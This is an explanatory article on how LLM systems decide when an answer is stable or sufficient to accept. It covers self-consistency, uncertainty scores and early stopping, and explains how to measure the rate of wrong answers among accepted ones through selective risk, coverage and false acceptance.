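# Measuring how often language model answers judged stable or sufficient are wrong

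## What it means to treat an answer as stable or sufficient

A large language model can give different answers to the same question on different runs. Software built on such a model needs some way to decide when an answer is good enough to return, or when the model can stop working on it. An *acceptance rule* is any test used to make this decision. Common rules are based on whether the model repeats an answer, how much probability it assigns to the answer, or whether further work still changes it. These rules don't compare the answer with the truth, so some wrong answers pass. Measuring how many requires a separate test on questions with known answers.

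A user who wants to wash a car at a car wash 100 meters away asks whether to walk or drive. The right answer is to drive, since the car has to be there. In *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*, Jo (2026) put this question 20 times to Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 Anthropic model, with no other instructions. The model defaulted to "walk" and never recommended driving. A system that asks 20 times and returns the most common answer would therefore have returned "walk".

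The failed responses gave different reasons for walking. Across all the prompts Jo tried, about 70% of them treated the question as one about distance, and about 20% added reasons such as saving fuel. The other 10% or so acknowledged that the car had to be at the car wash and recommended walking anyway. When Jo asked how the car would get washed if its owner walked, the model corrected itself in 95% of the bare-prompt runs, so it did not simply lack the relevant fact, although the question was a leading one. In *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026) show Gemini and DeepSeek making the same mistake at 50 meters. They also re-examined cases where models had noticed an obstacle of this kind and complied anyway, and found that the models could often state the relevant fact once the misleading task was removed.

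How stable the wrong answer is depends on the prompt. Jo got 17 correct answers out of 20 by telling the model to act as an advisor and write down the situation, task, action and result in order. A follow-up, *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026), reports 100 correct answers in 100 runs of Claude Sonnet 4.6 with the four-step instructions alone, and 0 in 20 with the same instructions inside a longer production prompt. Calling an answer stable therefore means little unless the conditions are stated. A *stable answer* is one that stays the same under a stated test, and a *stable error* is a stable answer that is factually wrong.

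### How one question yields many answers

At each step a language model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The program running the model picks one, appends it to the text and repeats. *Temperature*, or $T$, controls how strongly the pick favors the likelier tokens. If the model gives token $i$ the probability $p_i$, the program draws it with probability

$$p_T(i)=\frac{p_i^{1/T}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/T}}.$$

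At temperature $T=1$, the probabilities are unchanged. At $T=0.5$, probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 for two tokens become about 0.94 and 0.06. As $T$ approaches 0, the probability of choosing the most probable token approaches 1. Always choosing that token produces the *greedy answer*. A *sampled answer* comes from drawing tokens at random at a temperature above 0.

We learn almost nothing from getting the same greedy answer ten times, because greedy decoding leaves hardly any room for a different one. Jo sampled at a temperature of 0.7 for roughly this reason, since at 0 the answers to each prompt would have tended to be all correct or all wrong. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) used 0.5 or 0.7, depending on the model, in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, while the samples in Ding (2026), *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, were drawn at 1.0. The same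 model will usually look more stable at lower temperatures.

Many models write out intermediate steps before the final answer. This text is the *reasoning chain*. Different chains can arrive at the same answer, so the probability of answer $a$ to question $q$ is a sum over every chain $r$ that ends in it:

$$P(a\mid q)=\sum_r P(r,a\mid q).$$

Nobody can compute that sum for a real model, but sampling can estimate it. If 14 of 20 samples give the same answer, that answer's estimated probability is 0.7. *Agreement* is the share of samples that give the most common answer.

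The greedy answer is not necessarily the most common one, because choosing the most likely token at each step can lead to an unlikely solution. In an example from Wang and colleagues, a cyclist on a 60-mile trip stops after 20 miles and again 15 miles before the end, and the question is how far apart the stops are. With greedy decoding, Google's PaLM-540B subtracted 20 from 60 and answered 40. Two sampled chains reached the correct answer of 25, one by subtracting both distances from 60 and the other by placing the second stop at mile 45.

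Calling 25 correct requires a *reference answer*, which is the answer that the people who assembled the questions recorded as correct. Researchers have reference answers when they test a model, but a deployed system usually doesn't, which is why it needs an acceptance rule.

### Four kinds of acceptance rule

Agreement among independent samples is the most familiar basis for accepting an answer. The system runs the question several times and counts how many final answers match. Returning the most common answer is called *self-consistency*, and on its own it rejects nothing, because some answer is always the most common or tied for it. It becomes a test once the system adds a cutoff, such as 80% agreement, and does something else when agreement falls below it. Ding reports that people use the level of agreement to abstain from answering, to pass the question to a more expensive model, or to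 decide how many more samples are worth drawing. If the first few samples agree on an easy question, the system can stop sampling.

A system can instead set a threshold on an uncertainty score, a number representing how unsure the model is. *Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) describes several. One is the average log-probability of the tokens in the answer. Another, P(True), is the probability the model assigns to "true" when it is shown its own answer and asked whether it is true or false. Semantic entropy measures how widely the meanings of repeated samples spread. The first two take less compute because they need only one answer. A system can use any of the three to hold back doubtful answers or send them to a person. Such scores can also end a reasoning chain early. *Stop When Reasoning Converges* (2026) describes DEER, a method that draws a trial answer partway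 through the chain and computes a confidence from its token probabilities. In the version tested there, the model stops if that confidence exceeds 0.95.

An answer can be treated as stable when it stops changing within one reasoning chain. To save tokens, Liu and Wang (2025), in *Answer Convergence as a Signal for Early Stopping in Reasoning*, interrupt the chain at sentence boundaries, ask the model for its answer, and end the chain once a fixed number of consecutive answers match. The method needs no reference answers to run. In 500 chains that the small open model Qwen3-4B wrote for a set of mathematics problems, *Settle* (2026) found that 87.8% reached a correct answer early, typically about a fifth of the way through, and kept it. Stopping each chain at the ideal point would have cut the average length from 4,151 tokens to 1,704. But choosing that point required knowing which answers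 were correct, so a live system could not achieve this saving by watching for repeated answers.

A softer version of persistence compares probabilities instead of answers. *Think Less, Know More* (2026) computes the model's probability distribution over answers before and after each reasoning step. It stops the reasoning when the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two distributions, a measure of how much they differ, falls below a threshold. The paper calls this divergence information gain, but it only measures whether the distribution is still changing, and the distribution can settle on a wrong answer.

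The remaining basis for accepting an answer is accumulated information. *Anytime-Valid Answer Sufficiency Certificates for LLM Generation via Sequential Information Lift* (Shihab, Akter and Sharma, 2025) measures how much more probable each token is under a full model than under a deliberately weakened version, and stops generation when the running evidence crosses a statistical boundary. In *Adaptive Information Control for Search-Augmented LLM Reasoning* (2026), the search agent receives an instruction to stop after several searches in a row with low estimated usefulness. The method in *Conformal Information Pursuit for Interactively Guiding Large Language Models* (2025) asks questions until it estimates that another would add almost no information. All of these rules aim for a *sufficient answer*, one that is complete enough by the rule's own criterion to need no further generation, reasoning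 or search.

Medical diagnosis shows why such rules are appealing. *CaRT* (Liu, Qu and colleagues, 2025) studies a simulated doctor who questions a simulated patient and must decide when to stop and let a separate model give the diagnosis. Stopping early risks a wrong diagnosis, while stopping late wastes questions and can distract the diagnostic model with extra material. The method checks diagnoses for correctness only during training. The researchers find an exchange that raises the diagnostic model's success rate by at least 50%, then build a near-identical conversation in which a different final exchange leaves success below 30%. They train the doctor model to stop in the first case and continue in the second. Once trained, it receives only the conversation and stops if it resembles those that led to a correct diagnosis in training.

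### The origin of self-consistency

Wang and colleagues, a team at Google, first posted their paper in March 2022. The usual practice at the time was to prompt a model with worked examples so that it would write a reasoning chain, then take the single greedy answer. They proposed sampling many chains and holding a vote. With $m$ sampled answers $a_1,\dots,a_m$, the method returns

$$\hat a=\arg\max_a \sum_{i=1}^{m}\mathbf 1(a_i=a),$$

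which is just the answer with the most votes. With 40 samples per question, PaLM-540B's accuracy on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, rose from 56.5% to 74.4%. The method applies most directly where answers come from a fixed set, such as numbers or multiple-choice options. For free text, someone must first decide when two answers count as the same.

The vote relies on Wang and colleagues' hypothesis that correct reasoning processes, even when they differ, tend to agree in their final answers more than incorrect ones do. When a model is uncertain, its answers should vary, and the vote should discard the scattered ones. Wang and colleagues also found that agreement on GSM8K was highly correlated with accuracy, and suggested treating low agreement as a sign of low confidence. They compared the idea to a person who grows more confident after reaching the same conclusion in several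 ways.

The comparison with a person is limited because 40 samples from one model share the same weights, training data and prompt. Ding points out that a model may repeat an answer because every sample relies on the same memorized shortcut or misconception, or because the model tends to choose a particular position in a list of options. Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026) observe in *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency* that nearly all the samples can give the same plausible wrong option on a multiple-choice question. They conclude that agreement is "graded evidence, not certification".

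Reasoning chains may make wrong answers vary even less. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, tested two sizes of the same model family on five question sets, turning the reasoning chain on and off without changing the weights. In all ten comparisons, two wrong answers to the same problem were more likely to match when reasoning was on. This weakens the inference that if the samples agree, the model was not in doubt and is therefore right. It is not an argument against using reasoning, which also made the models wrong less often.

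These objections are consistent with the claim that voting raises average accuracy over a set of questions, since that can be true while a sizable share of the high-agreement answers are wrong.

### Repeating, finishing and being true

Much of the confusion about acceptance rules comes from treating three properties as one: whether the answer repeats, whether the work is finished, and whether the answer is true. An answer can repeat and be false, as "Walk" does. An answer can also repeat before a single reasoning chain is finished, as Mo, Zhao and Geng (2026) show in *Stable Answers, Unfinished Reasoning*. They interrupted a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model every 64 tokens on a mathematics problem and made it answer. It gave 37 ten times in a row. A rule that stops after three matching answers would have stopped at token 256 and returned 37. When allowed to continue, the model reached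 the correct answer, 46.

The ten matching answers all come from the same chain of reasoning, with each interruption reading a longer stretch of it. As Mo and colleagues put it, the agreement shows only that one line of reasoning has not changed its answer, and there are no separate lines to outvote a mistake. Each interruption also forces the model to give an answer even if it has not reached one, so the repeated 37 may have been little more than a placeholder. Stopping there would be a *premature stop*, a stop at an answer that the model would have changed had it continued.

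A researcher can check whether an answer is finished without knowing whether it is correct, by letting the model run to the end and seeing whether the answer changes. Shihab and colleagues use this test. They count an answer as sufficient at a given point if it matches the model's own final answer and the text at that point is syntactically complete, for example at the end of a sentence. Their statistical guarantee concerns premature stops, and they state that it does not cover factual errors. By their definition, a completed response recommending "walk" is sufficient because "walk" is the model's final answer.

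Liu and Wang read through chains by hand and found that a model sometimes changes a correct answer to a wrong one as it continues. Letting such a chain run to its end would avoid a premature stop but lose the correct answer. Distinguishing this case from the chain that went from 37 to 46 requires a reference answer or some other evidence from outside the model.

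## Defining the rate of wrong answers among accepted ones

With a reference answer for every question, a researcher can sort a system's answers into four groups, because the rule either accepts or rejects each answer and each answer is either correct or wrong. Suppose a system answers 1,000 questions, with these made-up results:

| | Correct | Wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 680 | 120 | 800 |
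| Rejected | 120 | 80 | 200 |
| Total | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |

A team that grades only the answers its users received can fill in only the top row, because the rejected row requires grading answers that no user saw.

Let $n_{AC}$ and $n_{AW}$ be the numbers of accepted answers that are correct and wrong, $n_{RC}$ and $n_{RW}$ the same for rejected answers, and $N$ the total. Then

$$\text{coverage}=\frac{n_{AC}+n_{AW}}{N}=\frac{800}{1000}=80\%$$

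$$\text{selective risk}=\frac{n_{AW}}{n_{AC}+n_{AW}}=\frac{120}{800}=15\%$$

$$\text{accepted-and-wrong share}=\frac{n_{AW}}{N}=\frac{120}{1000}=12\%$$

$$\text{false acceptance rate}=\frac{n_{AW}}{n_{AW}+n_{RW}}=\frac{120}{200}=60\%$$

Selective risk, the accepted-and-wrong share and the false acceptance rate all have the same numerator, the 120 accepted wrong answers. Their denominators are the accepted answers, all answers and the wrong answers, respectively. The rule also accepts 680 of the 800 correct answers (85%).

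With no rule at all, 200 of the 1,000 answers would be wrong, an error rate of 20%. The rule lowers this to 15% for the answers that get through, at the price of holding back 200 answers, 120 of them correct. If $e$ is the error rate without a rule, $f$ the false acceptance rate and $c$ the coverage, then

$$\text{selective risk}=\frac{e\,f}{c}=\frac{0.2\times 0.6}{0.8}=0.15.$$

So the rule only helps if $f$ is smaller than $c$, meaning that it accepts a smaller share of the wrong answers than of all answers. A rule that accepted 80% of answers at random would on average accept 80% of the wrong ones too, and selective risk would stay at 20%. A perfect rule with the same coverage would accept only the 800 correct answers and have a selective risk of 0.

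### Classifiers that can decline to answer

Engineers faced this problem long before language models. Chow (1957), in *An optimum character recognition system using decision functions*, studied machines that read characters distorted by noise or worn printing. One design goal was to minimize the error rate for a given rejection rate. In *Machine Learning with a Reject Option*, a survey of later work, Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021) distinguish two reasons for a model to decline to answer. The model may be unable to recover the right answer for inputs of a certain kind, or the input may be very different from anything in its training data.

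El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, gave the definitions of coverage and risk that later work uses. They pair a model $f$ with a selection function $g$. In the simplest case, $g(X)$ is 1 if the system accepts the model's answer to input $X$ and 0 if it rejects it. Coverage and risk are then

$$\Phi(f,g)=E[g(X)],\qquad R(f,g)=\frac{E[\ell(f(X),Y)\,g(X)]}{\Phi(f,g)},$$

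where $Y$ is the correct answer and $\ell$ is a loss, for example 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a correct one. In the invented example, $R$ is 0.12 divided by 0.80. These are expectations over all the inputs the system might receive, so a count from 1,000 questions only estimates them.

Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, applied the idea to image classifiers and called $R$ the selective risk. Their method takes a trained network and a confidence score, then searches for a cutoff that keeps selective risk below a chosen target with high probability. On ImageNet, a standard image-recognition test, it guaranteed an error rate of 2% with 99.9% probability while classifying almost 60% of the test images. All of these rates depend on what the tester counts as wrong, and here an image counted as correct if the right label was among the network's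 top five. They also plotted selective risk against coverage for many cutoffs, which gives a *risk–coverage curve*.

### Which decision each rate serves

Selective risk, the rate of wrong answers among accepted ones, is the relevant measure for someone who has just received an accepted answer. *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (Traub, Bungert and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a patient who wants to know how likely an accepted diagnosis is to be wrong. The diagnoses that the system withheld from other people are irrelevant to that patient's question.

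The accepted-and-wrong share is the proportion of all incoming questions that get a wrong answer from the service, here 120 per 1,000. Traub and colleagues call it *generalized risk* and recommend it for comparing methods during development, when nobody yet knows which cases the system will accept. An operator can use coverage to work out how many questions will go to the fallback, here 200 per 1,000. The false acceptance rate is the relevant measure when choosing the rule as an error detector. Here it is 60%, so the rule misses more errors than it catches.

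There is also the matter of what a rejection costs. MacIver (2020) argues in a blog post that trying to minimize "the" error rate of an accept-or-reject decision is a mistake, because each possible outcome has an error rate of its own. In the example, 15% of acceptances are wrong, and 60% of rejections are needless, since 120 of the 200 rejected answers were correct. (That this matches the false acceptance rate is a coincidence of the numbers.)

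*Performance measures for classification systems with rejection* (Condessa, Bioucas-Dias and Kovačević, 2015) weighs errors against rejections by assigning a penalty of 1 to each accepted error and $\rho$ to each rejection, with $\rho$ between 0 and 1. The rule in the example then has a total penalty of $120+200\rho$, compared with 200 for accepting everything, so it is worth using only if $\rho$ is below 0.4. If sending a rejected question to a human reviewer carries a tenth of the penalty for an error, the total is 140 and the rule is better than accepting everything. If it carries half the penalty, the total is 220 and the operator would do better without the rule. Selective risk is 15% in both cases, so it can't be used to tell them apart.

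Often nobody can assign a credible penalty to an error, so Geifman and El-Yaniv preferred to set a target for selective risk. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) analyzes both this approach and the one based on penalties. The best rule under a risk target accepts as many answers as possible without exceeding that target.

### How a weak rule can look good

A rule can have high coverage and still accept most wrong answers. Suppose it rejects only 10 of the 1,000 answers, all 10 of them wrong. Its coverage is 99%, and it accepts every correct answer. But it also accepts 190 of the 200 wrong answers, a false acceptance rate of 95%, and its selective risk is 19.2%, barely below the 20% error rate with no rule.

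A rule can get low values for selective risk, the accepted-and-wrong share and the false acceptance rate by rejecting almost everything. If it accepts only ten answers and all ten are correct, all three measures are zero, but the system is useless. El-Yaniv and Wiener point out that a classifier can trivially reach zero risk by rejecting every input. Condessa and colleagues note that two rules can both have 100% accuracy on accepted answers even though one of them also rejects many correct answers. Reports of selective risk therefore need to include coverage.

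Easy test questions can lower selective risk without any change in the rule. If the rule still accepts 60% of wrong answers and 85% of correct ones, but the model gets only 40 of 1,000 questions wrong, the rule accepts 24 wrong answers and 816 correct ones, for a selective risk of 2.9%. On a hard set of 1,000 questions, where the model gets 500 wrong, the rule accepts 300 wrong answers and 425 correct ones, for a selective risk of 41%. This calculation is simplified, because a real rule's acceptance rates would probably change with difficulty too. Still, selective risk measured on a benchmark is a poor estimate of selective risk in a product whose users ask harder questions.

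Dropping unreadable outputs before computing selective risk can also leave an easier set of questions. Ding compared several confidence signals on 50 graduate-level science questions. One was the model's stated confidence, which Ding's software could read for only 39 of the 50. Stated confidence had an area under the risk–coverage curve of 0.30 on those 39, compared with 0.44 for agreement on all 50 (lower is better). Ding warns that the 39 are a favorable subset and that the two figures are not directly comparable.

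The rate also depends on the denominator. Amador Díaz López (2026), in *From Denoising Dynamics to Endpoint Uncertainty in Diffusion Language Models*, studied masked diffusion models, which start from a row of blanks and fill them in over many steps. Four models answered 100 questions from each of four benchmarks, 20 times per question, giving 1,600 combinations of model and question. In 418 of these, the output settled early within the runs and at least 90% of the runs ended at the same answer. That answer was wrong in 78 combinations, which is about 19% of the 418 but only 5% of all 1,600.

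Those 78 errors are 4.9% of all the combinations, 13.4% of all the wrong ones, and 18.7% of the ones that passed both tests. Amador Díaz López reports the first two percentages. Someone deciding whether to trust an answer that has passed needs the third, and could easily mistake 4.9% for it. The 18.7% error rate is still well below the overall rate, which I calculate as about 36%, but coverage, the share of combinations that passed both tests, is only 26%.

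Papers sometimes report rates with different denominators. *Selective Risk Certification for LLM Outputs via Information-Lift Statistics* (Akter, Shihab and Sharma, 2025) reports 77% coverage at 2% risk, and also that its method blocks 96% of critical errors in high-stakes scenarios. The 2% is a share of the answers the system gave, while the 96% is a share of the critical errors, so the false acceptance rate for those errors is 4%. A reader can't convert one rate to the other without knowing how many errors there were before any were blocked.

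Even a comparison over every possible cutoff depends on the denominator. The usual summary, the area under the risk–coverage curve, averages selective risk over all levels of coverage. Traub and colleagues object that this puts far too much weight on the most confident errors. Suppose the most confident of 1,000 answers is wrong and the next nine are right. Selective risk is 100% when the rule accepts one answer and 10% when it accepts ten, but the share of all 1,000 answers that are both accepted and wrong is 0.1% in both cases. When Traub and colleagues averaged this share instead, the rankings of 13 confidence scores changed substantially on five of six data sets.

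### What would have happened next

The 120 accepted errors have different remedies. If the rule had let the model continue, the model might have corrected its answer, switched to a different wrong answer, or kept the same wrong answer to the end. Any change makes the stop premature, but stopping caused the error only if the model would have changed to the correct answer.

Suppose continuing would correct 30 of the 120 errors, turn 20 into other wrong answers and leave 70 unchanged. Selective risk across the 800 questions would fall from 15% to 11.3% if all 680 correct answers stayed correct, or to 13.8% if 20 of them became wrong. In the second case, a researcher who counted only changed answers would find 70, but couldn't tell that 30 improved accuracy, 20 reduced it and 20 had no effect on it.

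Luo and Yu (2026), in *Prediction Dynamics in Depth-Recurrent Language Models*, provide real counts of this kind. They used Huginn-3.5B, a model that runs its internal state through the same block of layers over and over, so that a researcher can extract an answer after any pass. On 128 multiple-choice questions from the MMLU benchmark, they compared intermediate answers with the answer after 32 passes:

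| Change by pass 32 | From pass 4 | From pass 16 |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong to correct | 24 | 4 |
| Wrong to another wrong answer | 30 | 10 |
| Same wrong answer kept | 47 | 68 |
| Correct to wrong | 7 | 6 |
| Correct answer kept | 20 | 40 |

Continuing past pass 4 corrected about a quarter of the 101 answers that were wrong at that point. Continuing past pass 16 corrected only 4 of 82 wrong answers, while 6 correct answers became wrong. These counts cover every question, not just those whose answers an acceptance rule would accept, so they don't show what happens to accepted errors in particular. But the share of errors that continuing corrects depends heavily on the stopping point. The final pass is also somewhat arbitrary, since it depends on the researcher's budget.

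A model can settle on its final wrong answer well before writing it down. *When Does a Language Model Commit?* (2026) measures which of a fixed set of answers a model favors as it writes the text leading up to its answer. In one test on a different family of tasks, 8 of the 10 wrong runs had already settled on the answer they eventually gave, so waiting for the model to finish would not have corrected those eight. Ten runs is too few to estimate a rate.

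An error that persists through one reasoning chain may not recur in fresh samples. The greedy answer of 40 to the cyclist problem survived to the end of its chain, but other chains reached 25. A new sample might fix such an error even though more reasoning in the old chain wouldn't. Amador Díaz López measured how early the output settled within each run and whether the runs agreed, using the same questions for both. In 1,013 of the 1,600 combinations, the output settled slowly within each run, but nearly all the runs ended at the same answer. The output settled early while the runs disagreed in only one combination. In these models, agreement across runs was common whether or not the output settled early.

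Measuring recurrence also requires a threshold. *When Local Definitions Are Missing* (2026) counts an error as "same wrong" if the greedy answer is wrong and all ten samples repeat it exactly, and as "majority wrong" if the error survives a majority vote. An error that appears in six of ten samples is therefore "majority wrong" but not "same wrong". The "majority wrong" count is the relevant one for a system that returns the most common answer.

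### When "wrong" is hard to define

All of these rates depend on a grader being able to mark every answer correct or wrong, which is hard when a question is ambiguous. For example, "How long is a sprint?" has different answers in running and software development. *When Local Definitions Are Missing* tests models on such terms without giving them the local definition. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash got 34.3% of 851 questions about glossary terms wrong in this condition, compared with 23.5% for terms from outside the glossary. The missing definitions may explain part of the gap, though the two sets of terms could differ in other ways.

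An answer can fit a reasonable reading of the question and still give the user false information because the model lacked relevant context. This answer is correct in a test of the model alone but wrong in a test of a whole product, which is supposed to supply that context. The tester has to choose what to measure before grading, or they will tend to choose whichever gives the better-looking number.

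Questions with several valid answers can cause errors in both acceptance and grading. A model asked to name a moon of Jupiter might alternate between Io and Europa. A rule based on matching answers may then reject its answer for low agreement, even though every sample is correct. If the reference lists only Io, the grader will mark Europa wrong, and a model that always gives Europa will be counted as making a stable error. The reference has to list every acceptable answer or describe what makes one acceptable.

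Outdated references can also make the measured error rate too high or too low. If 20 of the 120 accepted answers marked wrong turn out to be correct because the facts have changed since the reference was written, selective risk drops to 12.5%. But some of the 680 answers marked correct may match an outdated reference and now be false, and rechecking only the answers marked wrong would miss them. Putting a date in the question avoids much of this problem.

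Long answers are often partly right. *When Stability Fails* (2026) asked three language models to pick out genes that met a statistical threshold, and compared their lists with those from DESeq2, a standard analysis program. The models' lists barely changed between runs, but some only partly overlapped the DESeq2 lists and others did not overlap them at all. The study scores each list by its *Jaccard index*, the number of genes in both lists divided by the number in either. A tester could count a list as wrong if its index falls below a chosen cutoff. A tester could also count an answer as partly wrong, because the loss $\ell$ in El-Yaniv and Wiener's formula can take any value from 0 to 1.

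The two choices can give very different results. For example, 100 accepted answers might make ten claims each, with one false claim in every answer. The average loss is then 10%, but selective risk is 100% if one false claim makes an answer wrong. If all 100 false claims were in the same ten answers, both figures would be 10%.

A Jaccard index of 0 can mean a list of entirely wrong genes or an empty list, and the two should be treated differently. An empty list may be a claim that no gene qualifies, which is false if some do, or it may be an abstention. "I don't know" should also be treated differently from a wrong answer. If a model gives this response ten times in a row, the responses agree perfectly, and a rule that only counts matches will accept them.

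Suppose that 50 of the 120 accepted errors are replies of this sort. Treating them as abstentions lowers coverage to 75% and selective risk to 70 out of 750, or 9.3%. They don't count as rejected wrong answers, because there is no underlying answer to grade. The false acceptance rate is therefore 70 out of 150 wrong answers, or 47%. Abstentions should be counted separately, because otherwise a model could lower its selective risk by declining more often without anyone noticing the lost coverage.

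*Multilingual Large Language Models do not comprehend all natural languages to equal degrees* (2026) does the opposite and scores replies such as "unclear" and "maybe" as incorrect. This is defensible for a comprehension test in which every question has an answer. But a model also counts as stable on a question if all three of its attempts receive the same score. If the correct answer is "yes", then "no", "maybe" and "unclear" all score zero, so a model that gives those three different replies counts as stable.

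## Testing stability, grading correctness and sizing the sample

A tester can count the accepted and rejected, correct and wrong answers in six steps:

1. Fix the acceptance rule and its threshold, along with the model version, prompt and temperature.
2. Draw questions at random from the kind the system will face, leaving out any that helped to set the threshold.
3. Run the stability test and record which answers the rule accepts.
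4. Grade all the answers, including the rejected ones, without showing the grader the stability result.
5. Fill in the table of four counts, and list abstentions and unreadable outputs separately.
6. Calculate the rates, with an interval for each.

Fixing the threshold first keeps the tester from trying twenty thresholds and reporting the one that did best. Hiding the stability result matters because a person who knows that 15 samples agreed may look less carefully for a mistake. Feng, Zhang and Chen (2026), in *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection*, took similar precautions when comparing automatic graders. They sealed the graders' scores for 998 answers before human annotators labeled the answers, and the annotators saw only the question and the answer.

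It also helps to write down predictions before running the analyses that test them. Althoubi did this for sixteen numerical predictions. Five were wrong, and three of those led Althoubi to rewrite or withdraw a claim.

### Samples, temperature and wording

Tan and colleagues call an error self-consistent if the greedy answer and 15 samples all mean the same thing. Suppose a model gives a particular wrong answer with probability 0.9 each time. The chance that 15 independent samples all give it is

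$$0.9^{15}\approx 0.21.$$

So about four times out of five, the test would miss an error that the model makes nine times out of ten.

An answer with probability $p$ appears in all 15 samples with probability $p^{15}$, which is below 5% whenever $p$ is below $0.05^{1/15}\approx 0.82$. Fifteen matching samples therefore support a one-sided 95% lower bound of about 0.82 on the answer's probability. The model might still give a different answer nearly one time in five, and the matching answer may still be false.

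| Samples | Chance that all match if the answer has probability 0.9 | Lower bound on its probability if all match |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 43% | 0.69 |
| 15 | 21% | 0.82 |
| 30 | 4% | 0.90 |
| 50 | 0.5% | 0.94 |

A unanimity rule gets stricter with every extra sample, so two studies with different sample counts can report different numbers of stable errors for the same model. A cutoff such as 80% agreement depends less on the sample count. An answer with probability 0.9 meets that cutoff about 94% of the time with 15 samples and 99% of the time with 50. If the live system draws five samples, the tester should apply the stability rule to five samples too. Extra samples still help show how the model's answers are distributed.

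The lower bound also applies to one question at a time. Among 1,000 questions where the most likely answer has a probability of 0.8, about 35 would produce 15 matches by chance.

Temperature can matter more than the number of samples. In the earlier example with two possible tokens, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5 raised the likelier token's probability from 0.8 to 0.94. If each token is a complete answer, the chance that 15 samples all give the likelier one rises from about 3.5% to 40%. The right temperature for testing a product is the one it runs at, which may differ from the 0.5 that Tan and colleagues used or the 0.6 that Althoubi used.

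Testers also choose how to word the prompt. Ding used samples from 53 people on a graduate computer science course, who each wrote their own prompts, so the results include the effect of different wordings. Because nobody had logged the exact model versions, Ding reran part of the test on 48 science questions with one fixed prompt and a recorded version of GPT-4.1. Mean agreement was 0.89, the same as before. This is reassuring about the average, but results for individual questions could still have changed. A tester who wants a harder test can reword the question, shuffle the answer options, or reword the query partway through a chain, but should then report the result as specific to that harder test.

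### Deciding that two answers mean the same

Tan and colleagues compared free-text answers using a model that predicts whether one statement follows from another, a relation called *entailment*. They treated two answers as equivalent if each entailed the other.

Grouping answers by entailment can split answers that agree. *Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing* (2026) describes a model that named Canberra as the capital of Australia in nearly every sample, but added different invented details about its region and history. A short answer doesn't entail a longer one with extra claims, so the check reported near-maximum disagreement. The fix was to extract a short answer from each sample and compare those.

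An entailment model can also group together answers that differ. *Functional Entropy* (2026) applied one to programs, and the model put all the sampled programs in one group for over 80% of Python and SQL prompts. Uncertainty scores based on those groups were nearly useless for telling correct code from incorrect code. Grouping programs by behavior produced many more groups.

*Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that splitting lowers apparent agreement and merging raises it. The effect on selective risk depends on which answers the mistakes affect. Take the earlier example, where the rule accepts 800 of 1,000 answers and 120 of the 800 are wrong:

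- If the check splits 68 of the correct answers, the rule rejects them, and selective risk rises from 15% to 120 out of 732, or 16.4%.
- If it splits 60 of the wrong answers, selective risk falls to 60 out of 740, or 8.1%, and half the stable errors disappear from the count.
- If it merges conflicting answers and so lets in 50 answers that the rule should have rejected, 40 of them wrong, selective risk rises to 160 out of 850, or 18.8%.

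Requiring all the answers to agree magnifies small error rates in the equivalence check. The greedy answer and 15 samples make 120 pairs. If the check wrongly separated 1% of equivalent pairs, independently of one another, and one separated pair failed the test, only about 30% of truly unanimous sets would pass. Real mistakes probably cluster in a few awkward answers, so fewer of these sets would wrongly fail. Comparing each sample only with the greedy answer takes 15 comparisons, and about 86% would pass under the same assumptions.

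*Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Language Model Question-Answering via Token-Level Temperature Scaling* (2026) had an entailment model group ten short answers to each of 100 factual questions, and found the groups 94% accurate. Most of the errors put different ways of saying "I don't know" into separate groups. *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) found that a small entailment model reproduced human groupings roughly as well as a large language model did, without seeing the question. Adding the question can cause errors. In the routing study, putting each answer into a question-and-answer template made the check report disagreement between nearly identical texts. A tester should review some of the groups by hand before trusting the check on a new kind of answer.

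If the live system uses the same check, its mistakes are part of the rule and belong in the measurement. Correcting them would make the measured rule better than the one users depend on.

### When the surrounding context changes

The tests above check an answer under only one set of conditions. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Illusions of Confidence?*, changed the conditions. They took 995 factual questions that the open model Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct had answered correctly in all 30 samples. Before each question, they inserted a conversation in which several other AI agents all gave the same plausible wrong answer. Accuracy fell from 100% to 33.8%.

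They suspected that an answer holds up better when the model also knows related facts, and built a set of 2,000 questions to test this. Each question came with about eight others on related facts that did not change over time. A language model wrote the related questions, and each one needed approval from at least two of three human experts. If the model answers the main question correctly in a share $\hat p_0$ of samples, and the $m$ related questions in shares $\hat p_1,\dots,\hat p_m$, its *neighbor-consistency* score is

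$$S=\hat p_0\left(\prod_{i=1}^{m}\hat p_i\right)^{1/m}.$$

The second factor is a geometric mean, so a single related question that the model always gets wrong brings the score to zero.

One model always answered correctly that a railroad in Waldo County, Maine, started in Belfast. When asked separately whether Belfast is in Waldo County, it answered no. When Xu and colleagues added a text claiming that Burnham Junction was the place in Waldo County, the model changed its answer to Burnham Junction.

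They then compared the highest- and lowest-scoring 35% of questions, using only questions that each model had originally answered correctly in every sample. This time the prompt contained just one piece of misleading peer conversation. Accuracy fell by these amounts:

| Model | Highest-scoring questions | Lowest-scoring questions |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 16.0% | 25.7% |
| Qwen3-30B | 17.6% | 28.8% |
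| Qwen3-30B, reasoning version | 11.3% | 22.6% |
| OLMo-2-32B | 18.7% | 28.3% |

Low-scoring answers were more fragile than high-scoring ones in all four models, although the high-scoring ones were still quite fragile. Knowing related facts may not fully explain the difference, because the high-scoring questions also tended to be easier and about better-known subjects. The score may therefore partly measure familiarity. A live system also couldn't use the score directly to decide which answers to accept, since calculating it requires the correct answers to the related questions.

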